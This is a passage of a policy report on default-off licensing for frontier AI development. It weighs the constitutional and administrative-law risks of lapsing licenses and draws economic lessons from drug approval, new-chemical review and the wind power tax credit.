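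*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms for training and running a model, which people write, read and discuss, but not the model's weights. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a license to publish an encryption program, and two federal courts agreed that its source code was speech. The appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding precedent. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in 2000.

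Model weights, by contrast, are billions or trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody can read an idea in them. This is a weaker argument against First Amendment protection than it looks, because the Amendment plainly protects a recorded song, and a digital recording is also a string of numbers that only a machine can read. A better argument is that a recording reproduces what a person meant to express, whereas a developer does not choose most of what a model will write.

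A developer could also argue that blocking a model restricts its users, who express themselves through its output. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect output on that basis. The developer could also cite the right to receive speech, which the Supreme Court has recognized even for foreign propaganda. In 1983 the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. That ruling suggests that a government cannot avoid the First Amendment by regulating the materials used to produce speech, which today might include chips.

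The government's best reply is that it is regulating what software does. Courts have accepted limits on programs that gave trading advice, simulated a nuclear reactor or helped people make untraceable guns, sometimes without deciding whether the code was speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. As of September 2025, when Mark and Scher were writing, the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether software or the output of language models is protected speech.

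The legal risk of a default-off rule therefore depends on the stage it covers. Courts would call a license for training runs above 10²⁶ operations content-neutral, because it applies equally to a model that praises the government and one that condemns it. Such a rule has to serve an important public interest, but *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) held that content-neutral permits do not need *Freedman*'s safeguards, so a lapse should be easiest to defend at the training stage.

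A license for release is more open to legal challenge, because officials would test the model's output, for example whether it explains how to make a biological weapon. A court might call that a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think an AI rule could pass this test, though few rules do and a court might doubt that speculative risks are compelling enough. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training in peaceful dispute resolution for terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think biological weapons fit that precedent better than loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract. But the government in *Holder* was defending a judgment that Congress had made, and it would have no such judgment to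 defend if a release license lapsed because an office was understaffed.

### The Atomic Energy Act as a precedent

The US Atomic Energy Act has applied a default-off rule to information since 1946. Data on the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private researcher, produces it, and stays secret until officials declassify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Mark and Scher propose the act as a model for restricting dangerous AI research.

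Courts have only once tested a ban on publishing nuclear weapons information against the First Amendment. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, reasoning that a nuclear war could destroy everything, including free speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Under the Supreme Court's usual standard, from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher concede that this would be hard to show for AI research, because the government knew from experience what a nuclear bomb does and has no such demonstration for AI.

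The Atomic Energy Act is a better precedent for licensing machines than for restricting what researchers say. Since 1954 it has let private companies own and run reactors, but only with a license, and no court treats a reactor as speech. Congress can clearly forbid a dangerous industrial activity until an agency approves it. But the act is a poor precedent for letting a license lapse before the regulator decides on renewal, because a reactor's license continues during that time, as Indian Point's did.

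### What a company owns when its license ends

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing before an impartial official. A license can count as property during its term. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be at fault. Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act also requires an agency to give notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing a license, unless the violation was willful or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. In a 1908 case, the Court allowed Chicago to destroy rotten food before giving its owner a hearing.

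A fixed term can end without a hearing. David Roth taught at a Wisconsin state university on a one-year contract, and the university didn't renew it or explain why. The Supreme Court held in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that he had no right to a hearing, because his contract entitled him to one year and he only hoped for another. Mark and Scher conclude that lapsing licenses would spare the government the burden of an indefinite entitlement.

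On the same day, though, the Court ruled for Robert Sindermann, who had taught in the Texas state college system for ten years. His college had no formal tenure, but its official guide encouraged teachers to feel that they had it as long as their work was satisfactory. The Court held that such an understanding could create an entitlement. Routine renewal could create one for an AI developer too, because after 20 renewals without a serious review, the company could plausibly argue that everyone understood the license to be permanent.

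Free speech law requires a licensor of speech to use clear standards, so that officials cannot punish companies they dislike. But under property law, a statute that says the agency *must* renew whenever a company meets clear standards gives any company that meets them something close to a right to renewal. One solution is to keep the clear standards, accept that an applicant is owed a hearing on whether it meets them, and hold that hearing before the license ends.

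A company might also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires payment when the government takes private property for public use. Courts consider how much value the owner lost and whether the owner reasonably expected to keep it. After a lapse, a developer would still have its chips, which it could sell or use for other work, so a claim that it had lost everything would be weak. A claim for the money it had spent on a half-trained model would be stronger.

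The statute can shape those expectations. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government's use of its confidential test data. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had a protected expectation for data submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data submitted after Congress had changed the law. A developer that started a run under a statute that allowed permission to end partway through would be in much the same position as Monsanto after the change. A developer already training when Congress passed the statute would have a better case.

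Unequal treatment is a smaller worry. If a backlog stopped one company while its rival got a prompt renewal, the first could claim that the government had singled it out irrationally. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in 2000 from a homeowner whose village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for a water connection but only 15 feet from her neighbors. She had to show that the difference was intentional, and a developer delayed by a backlog usually could not show that.

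### Court orders that keep the work going

A developer denied renewal would probably ask a court to suspend the refusal while it sued. Under the timely-renewal rule, a suspension could let work restart, because the application would again count as undecided and the old license would revive. Without the rule, the company would still have an expired license and no new one. Justice William O. Douglas noted in *Pan-Atlantic* that courts have no authority to issue the permits themselves.

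Yet section 705 of title 5 of the U.S. Code lets a reviewing court "preserve status or rights" during a case, and a judge might read that as allowing a company to keep training after its license lapses. A judge would be tempted to read it that way if a computing cluster worth billions of dollars were standing idle and the government had made no finding of danger. If the lawsuit lasted a year, the company could finish its training run before it lost the case.

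Congress could forbid such orders. During the Second World War, it sent challenges to price controls to one special court and barred temporary injunctions against the controls, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). But that case concerned wartime prices, and a court would be much less willing to leave the company without any interim remedy if a lapse restricted speech.

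### How much Congress must decide itself

No existing agency could adopt a default-off rule for AI on its own. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency takes a step of great economic or political importance, and under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of their own powers.

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* looks for alternatives in current law and concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need a new statute. Its most ambitious idea relies on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president allocate scarce materials for national defense. In theory, the government could allocate chips only to companies that met licensing conditions. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and Mark and Scher think the act is too risky a basis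 for restricting AI because Congress wrote it to secure supplies.

A new statute need not settle every technical detail, but it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Congress would be wise to specify in the statute that licenses expire while an application is pending, rather than leave that decision to the agency, because the rule would let a regulator's delay halt a major industry.

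The agency would also have to keep its renewal test up to date. Mark and Scher say a significant rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a second review. That comes to at least 210 days, not counting drafting, which is more than two terms of a 90-day license. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from most of these steps. An exemption would let the agency replace an outdated test sooner, but also let a careless or partisan agency change the rules with little warning. Courts could still strike down an arbitrary test, and the agency would have a thinner record to defend it with because it would not have had to answer public comments.

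### Drafting a lapse that holds up

The statute should say that a license gives no right beyond its term, and the agency must treat licenses that way in practice. The Communications Act of 1934 says this about broadcast licenses, and it also requires broadcasters to waive any claim based on their past use of a frequency. But broadcasters came to expect renewal, and in 1996 Congress required the FCC to renew any station that had served the public and committed no serious violations. An AI agency could guard against the same expectation by giving written reasons for each renewal, based on new evidence.

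A deadline for the agency solves part of the problem in *FW/PBS*, and it should fall well before the license ends. With a one-year license, for example, the company could apply by day 180 and the agency would have until day 300 to decide. Those 120 days are slightly longer than METR's slowest review of Anthropic took. A designated court would rule by day 360, and the license would end on day 365. A company that qualified for renewal would then face a gap only if the agency or the court missed its deadline. However, the company's evidence would be six months old when the license ended, and officials would need a separate power to suspend work in an emergency.

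If the agency missed day 300, the company could treat its silence as a refusal and sue at once. Federal law already lets people do this when they have claimed compensation for an injury caused by a government employee and waited six months without an answer. For a training license, the court could order the agency to decide within a few weeks, with the expiry date still in force. For a release license that restricted speech, the government would have to justify the refusal, and it would probably lose if the agency had not reached a decision.

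That is a reason to apply the strict default narrowly. It could cover training runs above a computing threshold and the use of new models in AI research, but not papers or source code. For release, the statute could require the government to go to court within a fixed time if it wanted to block a model. Much of the danger arises before release, so this would give up less protection than it might seem to. A company whose license had lapsed could also keep serving customers with models the agency had already approved, which would make it harder for the company to persuade a judge that waiting for a ruling would ruin it. Congress should also add a clause that keeps the training rule in force if a court strikes down the release rule.

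## What prior approval and expiry dates cost

A default-off rule has economic costs even if courts uphold it. Requiring approval delays work that would have been safe, and letting approval expire creates uncertainty, because investors must guess whether a permission will last as long as the projects that depend on it. These two costs need to be measured separately. A license that takes two years to get but never expires causes a lot of delay and little uncertainty, while a 90-day license that officials always grant overnight causes almost no delay but leaves investors unsure about the next one.

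American regulation offers evidence on both prior approval and expiry dates. Congress changed the rule for drugs in 1962, and for new chemicals in 2016, from "allowed unless the regulator objects" to "forbidden until the regulator approves". The best evidence on the uncertainty that expiry dates create comes from a tax credit for wind power that Congress repeatedly let expire.

### New drugs after 1962

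In 1962, Congress ended the automatic approval that new drugs had received after 60 days under the 1938 drug law. The sedative thalidomide had by then caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. From then on, a new drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it, however long that took. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas estimated that the average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, though they admit their data are crude.

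The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost in 1973. An average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) reached the market each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman modeled drug companies as responding, after a lag, to demand, using measures such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to forecast how many drugs would have appeared later without the 1962 amendments, and attributed the whole shortfall to them. By this method, the amendments explained the entire decline. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman also found that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug and had a net cost of $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

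The main criticism is that this method attributes to the law the effects of everything that changed after 1962 except demand. Drug companies might already have made the easier discoveries. Laboratory science had improved, so careful firms would have run more expensive tests anyway. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that fewer risky drugs would have entered testing even if the FDA's whole staff "had gone fishing". The FDA itself argued that the number of important new drugs had not fallen, though Grabowski and colleagues note that most academic lists of important drugs show a decline.

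To separate the law from these other causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain. British companies had the same science and the same scare, but until 1971 they did not have to prove formally that a drug worked. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. From this and similar comparisons, they estimate that the amendments raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase. They chose assumptions that would understate the effect of regulation, so the cost was probably large, though smaller than Peltzman thought.

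It is much less clear how much of that cost came from reversing the default. The amendments also required proof of effectiveness and gave the FDA control over human trials, and the extra trials probably cost more than the loss of automatic approval. The old default was also weaker in practice. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days.

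Supporters of the amendments expected fewer useless and dangerous drugs. Peltzman's evidence on useless drugs is discouraging, because experts rated fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962. Protection against another thalidomide is harder to measure, because a disaster that happens once in several decades will usually be missing from an eight-year comparison, whether or not the law prevents such disasters.

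### New chemicals after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the EPA 90 days before it began making a new chemical. If the agency did nothing, the company could start. The company did not have to test the chemical first, and most notices contained no data on health effects. In 2016 Congress changed the law so that the EPA must make a formal determination about a new chemical's risk before anyone can manufacture it.

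The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in February 2023 that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines (*EPA Chemical Reviews*). Among reviews completed from 2017 to 2022, the EPA typically decided within the initial 90 days less than 10% of the time, a finding GAO repeated in January 2025. The National Law Review puts the total at 1,163 reviews and reports that between 53% and 90% of them, presumably depending on the year, took longer than the 180 days the law allows even with an extension. The American Chemistry Council, the manufacturers' trade group, says a review can take a year or longer (Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*).

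The EPA mainly blames its chemical review delays on a shortage of money and staff. In 2023 GAO also pointed to staffing, saying the agency had planned its workforce badly, but in 2025 it put more weight on the lack of a standard review process, which is closer to the manufacturers' view (Borst 2025, *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*). One manufacturer told GAO that it didn't know what to submit because the EPA's guidance dated from June 1997, according to Manufacturing Dive.

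The claimed safety gain from the 2016 law is that every new chemical now gets an explicit finding on its risk. Under the old system, a chemical could reach the market because nobody had looked at it. But some of the harm from chemicals takes decades to appear, so nobody can yet compare the illnesses prevented with the months lost.

Most of the remedies from GAO, manufacturers and the EPA keep the new default and are meant to speed up the reviews. GAO wants a systematic process for managing reviews and measuring performance. Manufacturers asked for more reviewers, clearer requirements and a visible timeline. In December 2024 the EPA changed its rules to require fuller information at the start, so that reviewers would not have to redo their work when missing data arrived. The U.S. House put both GAO reports into the record of a hearing in the Congress that began in January 2025.

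The EPA faces much less pressure over new chemicals than it did over its hazardous waste deadlines. A late chemical review hurts one manufacturer, and the only automatic penalty for the EPA is having to refund the company's fee. The agency also handles almost 200 separate chemical reviews a year, whereas for waste it had a few large sets of rules to write.

### What similar delays would do to AI

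An AI licensing office would have far fewer applicants than the EPA, and each would be rich enough to make its complaints heard. But every application would be harder to judge than a typical chemical. The EPA program misses its first deadline more than 90% of the time, so the 2% rate of missed renewals assumed earlier for illustration looks optimistic.

How much delay a review causes depends on which step it holds up. If regulators took six months to approve each public release and research continued in the meantime, customers would get every model six months late, but the delay would not grow with each generation. If the same review held up the use of a new model in research, each delay would slow work on the next model, as in Gould and Bostock's estimate for waiting periods.

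The drug estimates count the delay of a good drug only as a loss. With AI, people who want to slow development count some of the delay as a benefit, because it gives researchers and governments time to prepare. But the same delay harms patients who could have used a medicine designed with a better model. A fair estimate would have to include both the benefit and the harm, and there is no historical case from which to estimate the benefit.

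Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, raises a different objection. Approval is expensive, and established companies can afford it more easily than startups can, so licensing may protect them from competition (Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*). A high computing threshold would answer much of this objection, because smaller companies would not need a license. On the cluster in the earlier chip example, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29 days and costs about $140 million, assuming a round price of $2 an hour for each of the 100,000 chips. A company that can pay that much can probably also pay a few million dollars for a safety case. The objection would become stronger if computing became much cheaper while the threshold stayed the same.

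Lyons also doubts that AI resembles medicine closely enough for drug-style approval to work. A drug's chemistry is fixed, but a model can respond to an almost unlimited range of inputs in ways its developer cannot predict. If so, AI reviews could take longer than drug reviews and still provide less protection.

Officials may also face different incentives at first approval and at renewal. A regulator who approves a dangerous product gets blamed, while the people a delayed product would have helped rarely know it. This encourages regulators to be slow with first approvals, but at renewal they are under pressure to say yes. The same office could therefore be too slow with new developers and too lenient with existing ones.

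### How wind power reacted to an expiring credit

Since 1992 the US government has given owners of new wind farms a tax credit for each unit of electricity they produce. To qualify, a farm had to start operating before a deadline that Congress kept moving. It then got the credit for its first ten years. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012), Congress let the credit expire three times between 1999 and 2004 and each time restored it retroactively several months later.

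The table shows what happened to new wind capacity. The first three percentages are the wind industry's own widely quoted figures, and the last is from RMI's *Fickle Winds* (2014).

| Credit expired | Congress renewed it | Change in new capacity the next year |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | December 1999 | −93% in 2000 |
| December 2001 | March 2002 | −73% in 2002 |
| December 2003 | October 2004 | −77% in 2004 |
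| December 2012 | January 2013 | −92% in 2013 |

In two of the four years, 2000 and 2013, the credit was in force almost the whole time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Production Tax Credit for Renewable Energy* notes that Congress passed the 2013 renewal only two days after the deadline. But a wind farm takes 12 to 18 months to develop, so developers who had stopped planning in 2012 had little to build in 2013. Manufacturing had also suffered while the credit was still available. RMI cites industry reports that about 5,000 manufacturing jobs disappeared between December 2011 and December 2012.

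These percentages exaggerate the loss, because developers rushed to finish before each deadline. They installed about 13 gigawatts in 2012, a record, and about 1.1 in 2013. The average of the two years is about 7 gigawatts, slightly above the 2011 total. Before the deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Renewable Electricity* cited forecasts of 10 to 12 gigawatts for 2012. The forecasts for 2013 were 1 to 2 gigawatts if the credit expired and only 2 to 4 if Congress extended it. At the midpoints of these ranges, new capacity would fall by 86% without an extension and 73% with one. Much of the fall would therefore have happened even with an extension, although the forecasts that assumed one were low partly because developers had already held back orders for fear that the credit would expire.

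The 2010 dip is weaker evidence. RMI attributes that year's 43% fall to the mere threat that the credit would end, but the EIA attributes it mainly to the financial crisis, cheap natural gas and a shortage of investors with enough taxable income to use the credit. The EIA's explanation seems better, since wind farms could still get the credit and Congress faced no deadline that year.

### Why doubt can be worse than a refusal

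In *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment*, Barradale explains how uncertainty about the credit can stop a project that would go ahead if the developer knew it would get the credit or knew it would not. Most wind developers needed a long-term contract with an electric utility before a bank would lend to them. Suppose the electricity costs 5 cents a unit to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents.

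- If the credit is certain, the developer's net cost is 3 cents and the two sides can sign at that price.
- If the credit is certainly gone, they can sign at 5 cents, provided that wind power is worth that much to the utility.
- If nobody knows, the bank assumes there will be no credit, so the developer cannot accept less than 5 cents. The utility will not pay more than 3, because the developer would pocket the difference if Congress renewed the credit. Both sides wait.

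A contract with one price for each outcome would have solved the problem, but utilities did not use them, partly because they did not want Congress to learn what they would pay without the credit. In Barradale's 2006 survey of the industry, respondents expected about a third as many projects to go ahead if the credit ended permanently. That is a fall of two-thirds, smaller than the fall in any of the four years in the table. The comparison is rough because of the rush before each deadline and because fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part in the survey.

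*The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty* (Chen, 2023) estimates from the timing of wind projects that investors in 2011 behaved as if the chance of renewal was about 30%. Without that uncertainty, it estimates, about half the projects started that year would have come roughly three and a half years later, with better turbines. The total number of projects over eleven years would have been about the same, but they would have produced 8.7% more electricity, and society would have gained $5.9 billion after subtracting subsidies. On this evidence, the main harm from the uncertainty was that investors built too early.

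An expiring AI license could also encourage companies to rush. A company whose permission might end on 30 June has a reason to start its next training run in spring, with whatever safeguards are ready, instead of waiting until autumn. That would be worse than an accounting cost, because the rule is meant to slow dangerous work. A license that expired after a set amount of computing, rather than on a set date, would weaken this incentive.

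The comparison with wind power may still understate the risk to AI investors. A wind farm that had qualified kept its credit for the full ten years, so an expiry date threatened only new projects. If a license covered everything an AI company did, its expiry would threaten the company's existing business too.

### Thirty-year leases and ninety-day licenses

Very large sums depend on future AI work. In October 2026 Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, as 凤凰网 reported. About $1.3 trillion is for lease payments and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Meta alone has committed more than $800 billion, nearly half of it to data center leases that have not yet begun and that run for up to 30 years. The total overstates exposure to AI because it includes some unrelated items, such as payments for content and consumer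 devices, but it leaves out existing debts and leases.

Morgan Stanley also found roughly $3 trillion in commitments that do not yet appear on the balance sheets of seven large technology companies, in addition to about $770 billion that does (Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026)). Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) puts leases that had not yet begun at $1.09 trillion for the same five companies that Bloomberg covered. The reporter, Murugaboopathy, warned that if demand for computing is lower than expected, the companies could be left paying for long-lived capacity that is hard to shed.

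A 30-year lease spans about 120 licenses of 90 days. If each renewal carried a 1% chance of permanent refusal, permission would have only about a 30% chance of lasting the whole lease. But few lenders need to be certain that it will last that long. They need to know whether the building could still earn its rent if training stopped, which depends on what is in it.

| Asset | Likely effect if training stops but existing models keep running |
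|---|---|
| Land, buildings and power connections | They keep most of their value, because other computing businesses can use them. |
| AI chips | They can serve customers, but a surplus would push down the price of computing. |
| Links that join tens of thousands of chips into one machine | They lose much of their value, since large training runs need them most. |
| Existing models | They could earn money for longer if no better model replaced them, or lose customers to developers the rule does not reach. |
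| Half-finished models | They are worth little unless training resumes. |
| Leases and power contracts | The company still has to pay. |

The example company in Larsen and Dean's reallocation plan would have about 2.7 times as much computing to sell as before. If it sold all of it, its revenue would fall only if the price dropped by more than 63%. Demand for AI has been strong enough that one company could plausibly maintain its revenue this way, but the price could fall a long way if every developer switched its chips at the same time.

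The loss would also be uneven. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing to many kinds of customers, which gives them some protection. A company that borrowed to build a single data center for one AI developer lacks that protection, and so do investors who bought the developer's shares in the hope of much better models. A halt could sharply cut the value of those shares even if every chip stayed in use.

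Some losses after a licensing law would have other causes. Gerut (2026) observes in *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing binge* that almost every major investment boom of the past 200 years has ended in bankruptcies and consolidation. Alphabet and Meta are already spending more cash than they bring in. If AI investment fell after Congress passed a default-off rule, economists would have as much trouble isolating the rule's effect as Peltzman had with the drug amendments.

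### What a halt partway through a run wastes

Developers save copies of a model's weights during training so that a chip failure doesn't ruin the whole run. If a license lapses during training, the company loses only the work since the last copy, usually hours at most, and can continue from there once it has permission.

The main waste is idle equipment. The five-installment run in the earlier chip example takes 145 days on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster costs $4.8 million a day and the whole run costs about $700 million. If the regulator refuses the third installment, the company has already spent about $280 million, and it loses most of that if the refusal is permanent. If approval comes 30 days late, the idle chips cost $144 million, or less if the company can use them for something else.

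The expected cost therefore depends heavily on how reliable the office is. The run needs four renewals, and this table assumes that each missed renewal stops all 100,000 chips for 30 days.

| Share of renewals missed | Average idle days per run | Average cost | Addition to the cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | $12 million | 2% |
| 10% | 12 | $58 million | 8% |
| 90% | 108 | $518 million | 74% |

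A developer could easily absorb the cost in the first row. The last row applies the EPA's record on new chemicals, and at that rate few companies would plan a run in installments. Most would instead lobby to repeal the law or move the work abroad.

A second kind of waste arises because a run that stops early misses the final phase of training. Developers usually adjust the weights in large steps for most of a run and in much smaller steps near the end, and those small steps produce a good part of the improvement. A model from a run stopped at two-fifths will therefore be weaker than one the company had planned from the start to train with that much computing. The company could recover some of the loss by skipping ahead to the final phase, but that would take more computing and produce a more capable model, which a worried regulator might not allow.

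Long halts also make the training run out of date. After six months, a company may have better data and methods and prefer to start over. OpenAI started over after its September pause, though for safety reasons. For a short halt, all these losses are small compared with the cost of a data center. Ninety days is about 5% of a chip's five-year life and less than 1% of a 30-year lease.

### Longer terms, earlier decisions and a narrower lapse

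The simplest remedy for uncertainty is a longer license, but the wind forecasts suggest that this makes disruption less frequent without making it less severe. For a three-year extension of the credit from 2013, analysts at Bloomberg New Energy Finance forecast that developers would build 4 gigawatts in the first year, 5 in the second and about 10 in the third, as they rushed to beat the new deadline. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with a permanent credit, under which construction would be steadier but peak at only about 4 gigawatts a year. For AI, a longer license would also delay any halt that depends on the license expiring.

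Staggering the end dates protects against a different problem, the failure of the licensing office. If six developers held annual licenses that all ended on 30 September, a government shutdown in October could stop all six. If one license ended every two months, a six-week shutdown would affect at most one developer. With 90-day licenses, one would end every 15 days, and the same shutdown would affect about three. The companies that had to stop would complain that their rivals could continue, and that pressure might persuade officials to extend the licenses without a review.

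There is better evidence for deciding on renewal well before the end date. In one of Chen's simulations, investors learned whether Congress would renew the credit before committing to a project. The rush shrank even though the average chance of renewal stayed the same. Late decisions helped much less. In December 2014 Congress revived the wind credit for a year that had only two weeks left, which gave developers almost no time to start new projects. An AI company that knew in month ten whether it could train after month twelve could reschedule a run, rent out its chips or negotiate with its lenders. But officials would be deciding on older evidence. The EPA's record also shows that a deadline for the agency achieves little if nobody in government suffers when the agency misses it.

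An AI company could share some of the remaining risk with its landlord through a contract that sets one rent while the company has permission to train and a lower one if the license lapses. In return, the landlord would probably want a higher rent while the license is in force. Wind developers never managed to get this kind of two-price contract.

An orderly wind-down would give the company time to save its work, move chips to other uses and keep its promises to customers, but it is difficult to decide what the company may finish. Under a "safe harbor" for wind power, developers who had spent more than 5% of a project's cost by the end of 2013 could complete it later and still get the tax credit. They started so many projects that construction reached a record level by the end of the year, after the worst year for installations in a decade (Breaking Energy's *Desperately Seeking Stability*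 (2014)). If an AI law let companies finish any training run they had started, they would start as many as possible before the license ended. A fixed allowance of computing for the wind-down would prevent this, and it could exclude further training.

Reducing a permission in steps does not necessarily avoid the rush either. Congress later agreed to phase out the wind credit, but the EIA's *Tax credit phaseout encourages more wind power plants to be added* (2019) forecast that developers would add 12.7 gigawatts in 2019, close to the 2012 record, as they hurried to qualify for the higher rates.

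The most promising remedy is to let permission expire only for new capability. Approved models could keep running, but permission to train a stronger model or use it for research would need renewal. Barradale found that wind power investors regarded the credit for an operating wind farm as certain for ten years, but rarely counted a similar subsidy for public utilities because Congress had to fund it every year. Lenders to an AI company could likewise base a loan on what its approved models earn and treat income from future models as a bonus. Shareholders would bear most of the risk of a lapse, and they can spread it across many companies more easily than the owner of a single data center can.

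This would also make officials more willing to let a license lapse, because hospitals and businesses would not lose their software. But it would give companies a reason to get models approved before the rules tightened. It would not address a danger that appeared in a model already in use, or research that used approved models to design better ones below the training threshold. Officials would still need an emergency suspension power for those cases.

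## Who resists permission rules, who supports them and why

Hardly anyone in the American debate says companies should be free to keep running a dangerous model. People disagree about who should stop it and what should happen if nobody decides. The table separates these two questions. It includes David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party.

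| Who | The halt they accept | If officials do nothing under their plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | A halt to all development above a computing threshold | The work stays stopped. |
| Altman and Brockman of OpenAI | A halt at capability limits that developers share | The limits stay in place, but no official enforces them. |
| Amodei of Anthropic | A government order against a particular model or training run | The work goes on, with a fixed wait before a new model helps to build the next. |
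| Center for American Progress | A temporary government restriction that courts can review | The work goes on. |
| Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute | A company's own decision, under pressure from lawsuits | The work goes on. |
| Sacks | A company's own decision, under pressure from lawsuits and the market | The work goes on. |

Only Sanders and Casar would use the law to keep work stopped when officials take no action. The others all accept some kind of halt, so most of the resistance is to making a halt the default.

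### How the companies changed course

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away" (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023). A company would keep its license unless the agency revoked it, so the plan was default-on once a company had its license. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. This was looser, because a company that only has to register can start work as soon as it has told the government.

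Two years later, at a Senate hearing on competition with China, Altman said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI, according to giga.law's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he thought the United States was not far ahead and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

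OpenAI's position changed again in 2026, after the government's export controls on Anthropic showed that it would intervene. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). By September Altman was calling the voluntary review of the next model, Astra, a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

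Altman's first two positions suited the mood of the hearings where he gave them, but that explains the third less well. By October, lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI leaders as a serious political liability (Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*), so calling for limits was not an obvious way to please them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it exceeds people. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*).

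Anthropic moved more steadily toward binding rules. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company at first asked only for transparency laws, because rules written before the risks were clear could easily miss them. Anthropic had seen with its own voluntary policies that most of the effort of complying with a fixed list of requirements could go to things that turned out to matter little. In June 2026 Amodei said it was time for binding rules modeled on those for aviation. They would let the government block or reverse a release, but only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. The November outline extended this power to training.

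Amodei still opposes a general pause, though not under all conditions. In the November essay, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company also suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, provided that the leading developers took part and could show that they had stopped (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Much of Anthropic's objection is therefore to a pause that some competitors would ignore.

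### Why a company may accept a wait but not a lapse

A 60-to-90-day wait delays a company by a known amount of time. The company can schedule its next project around the wait, which ends even if the regulator is slow. A government power to block is less predictable, but officials have to decide to use it and give reasons that a judge can examine. Under an expiring license, every delay at the regulator hurts the company, including delays that have nothing to do with its models.

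An expiring license also lets a hostile official punish a company by ignoring its application, without having to issue an order and defend it, as a power to block would require. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this, because the Defense Department has been fighting since February to designate it a "supply chain risk". Amodei wants any blocking power to come with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

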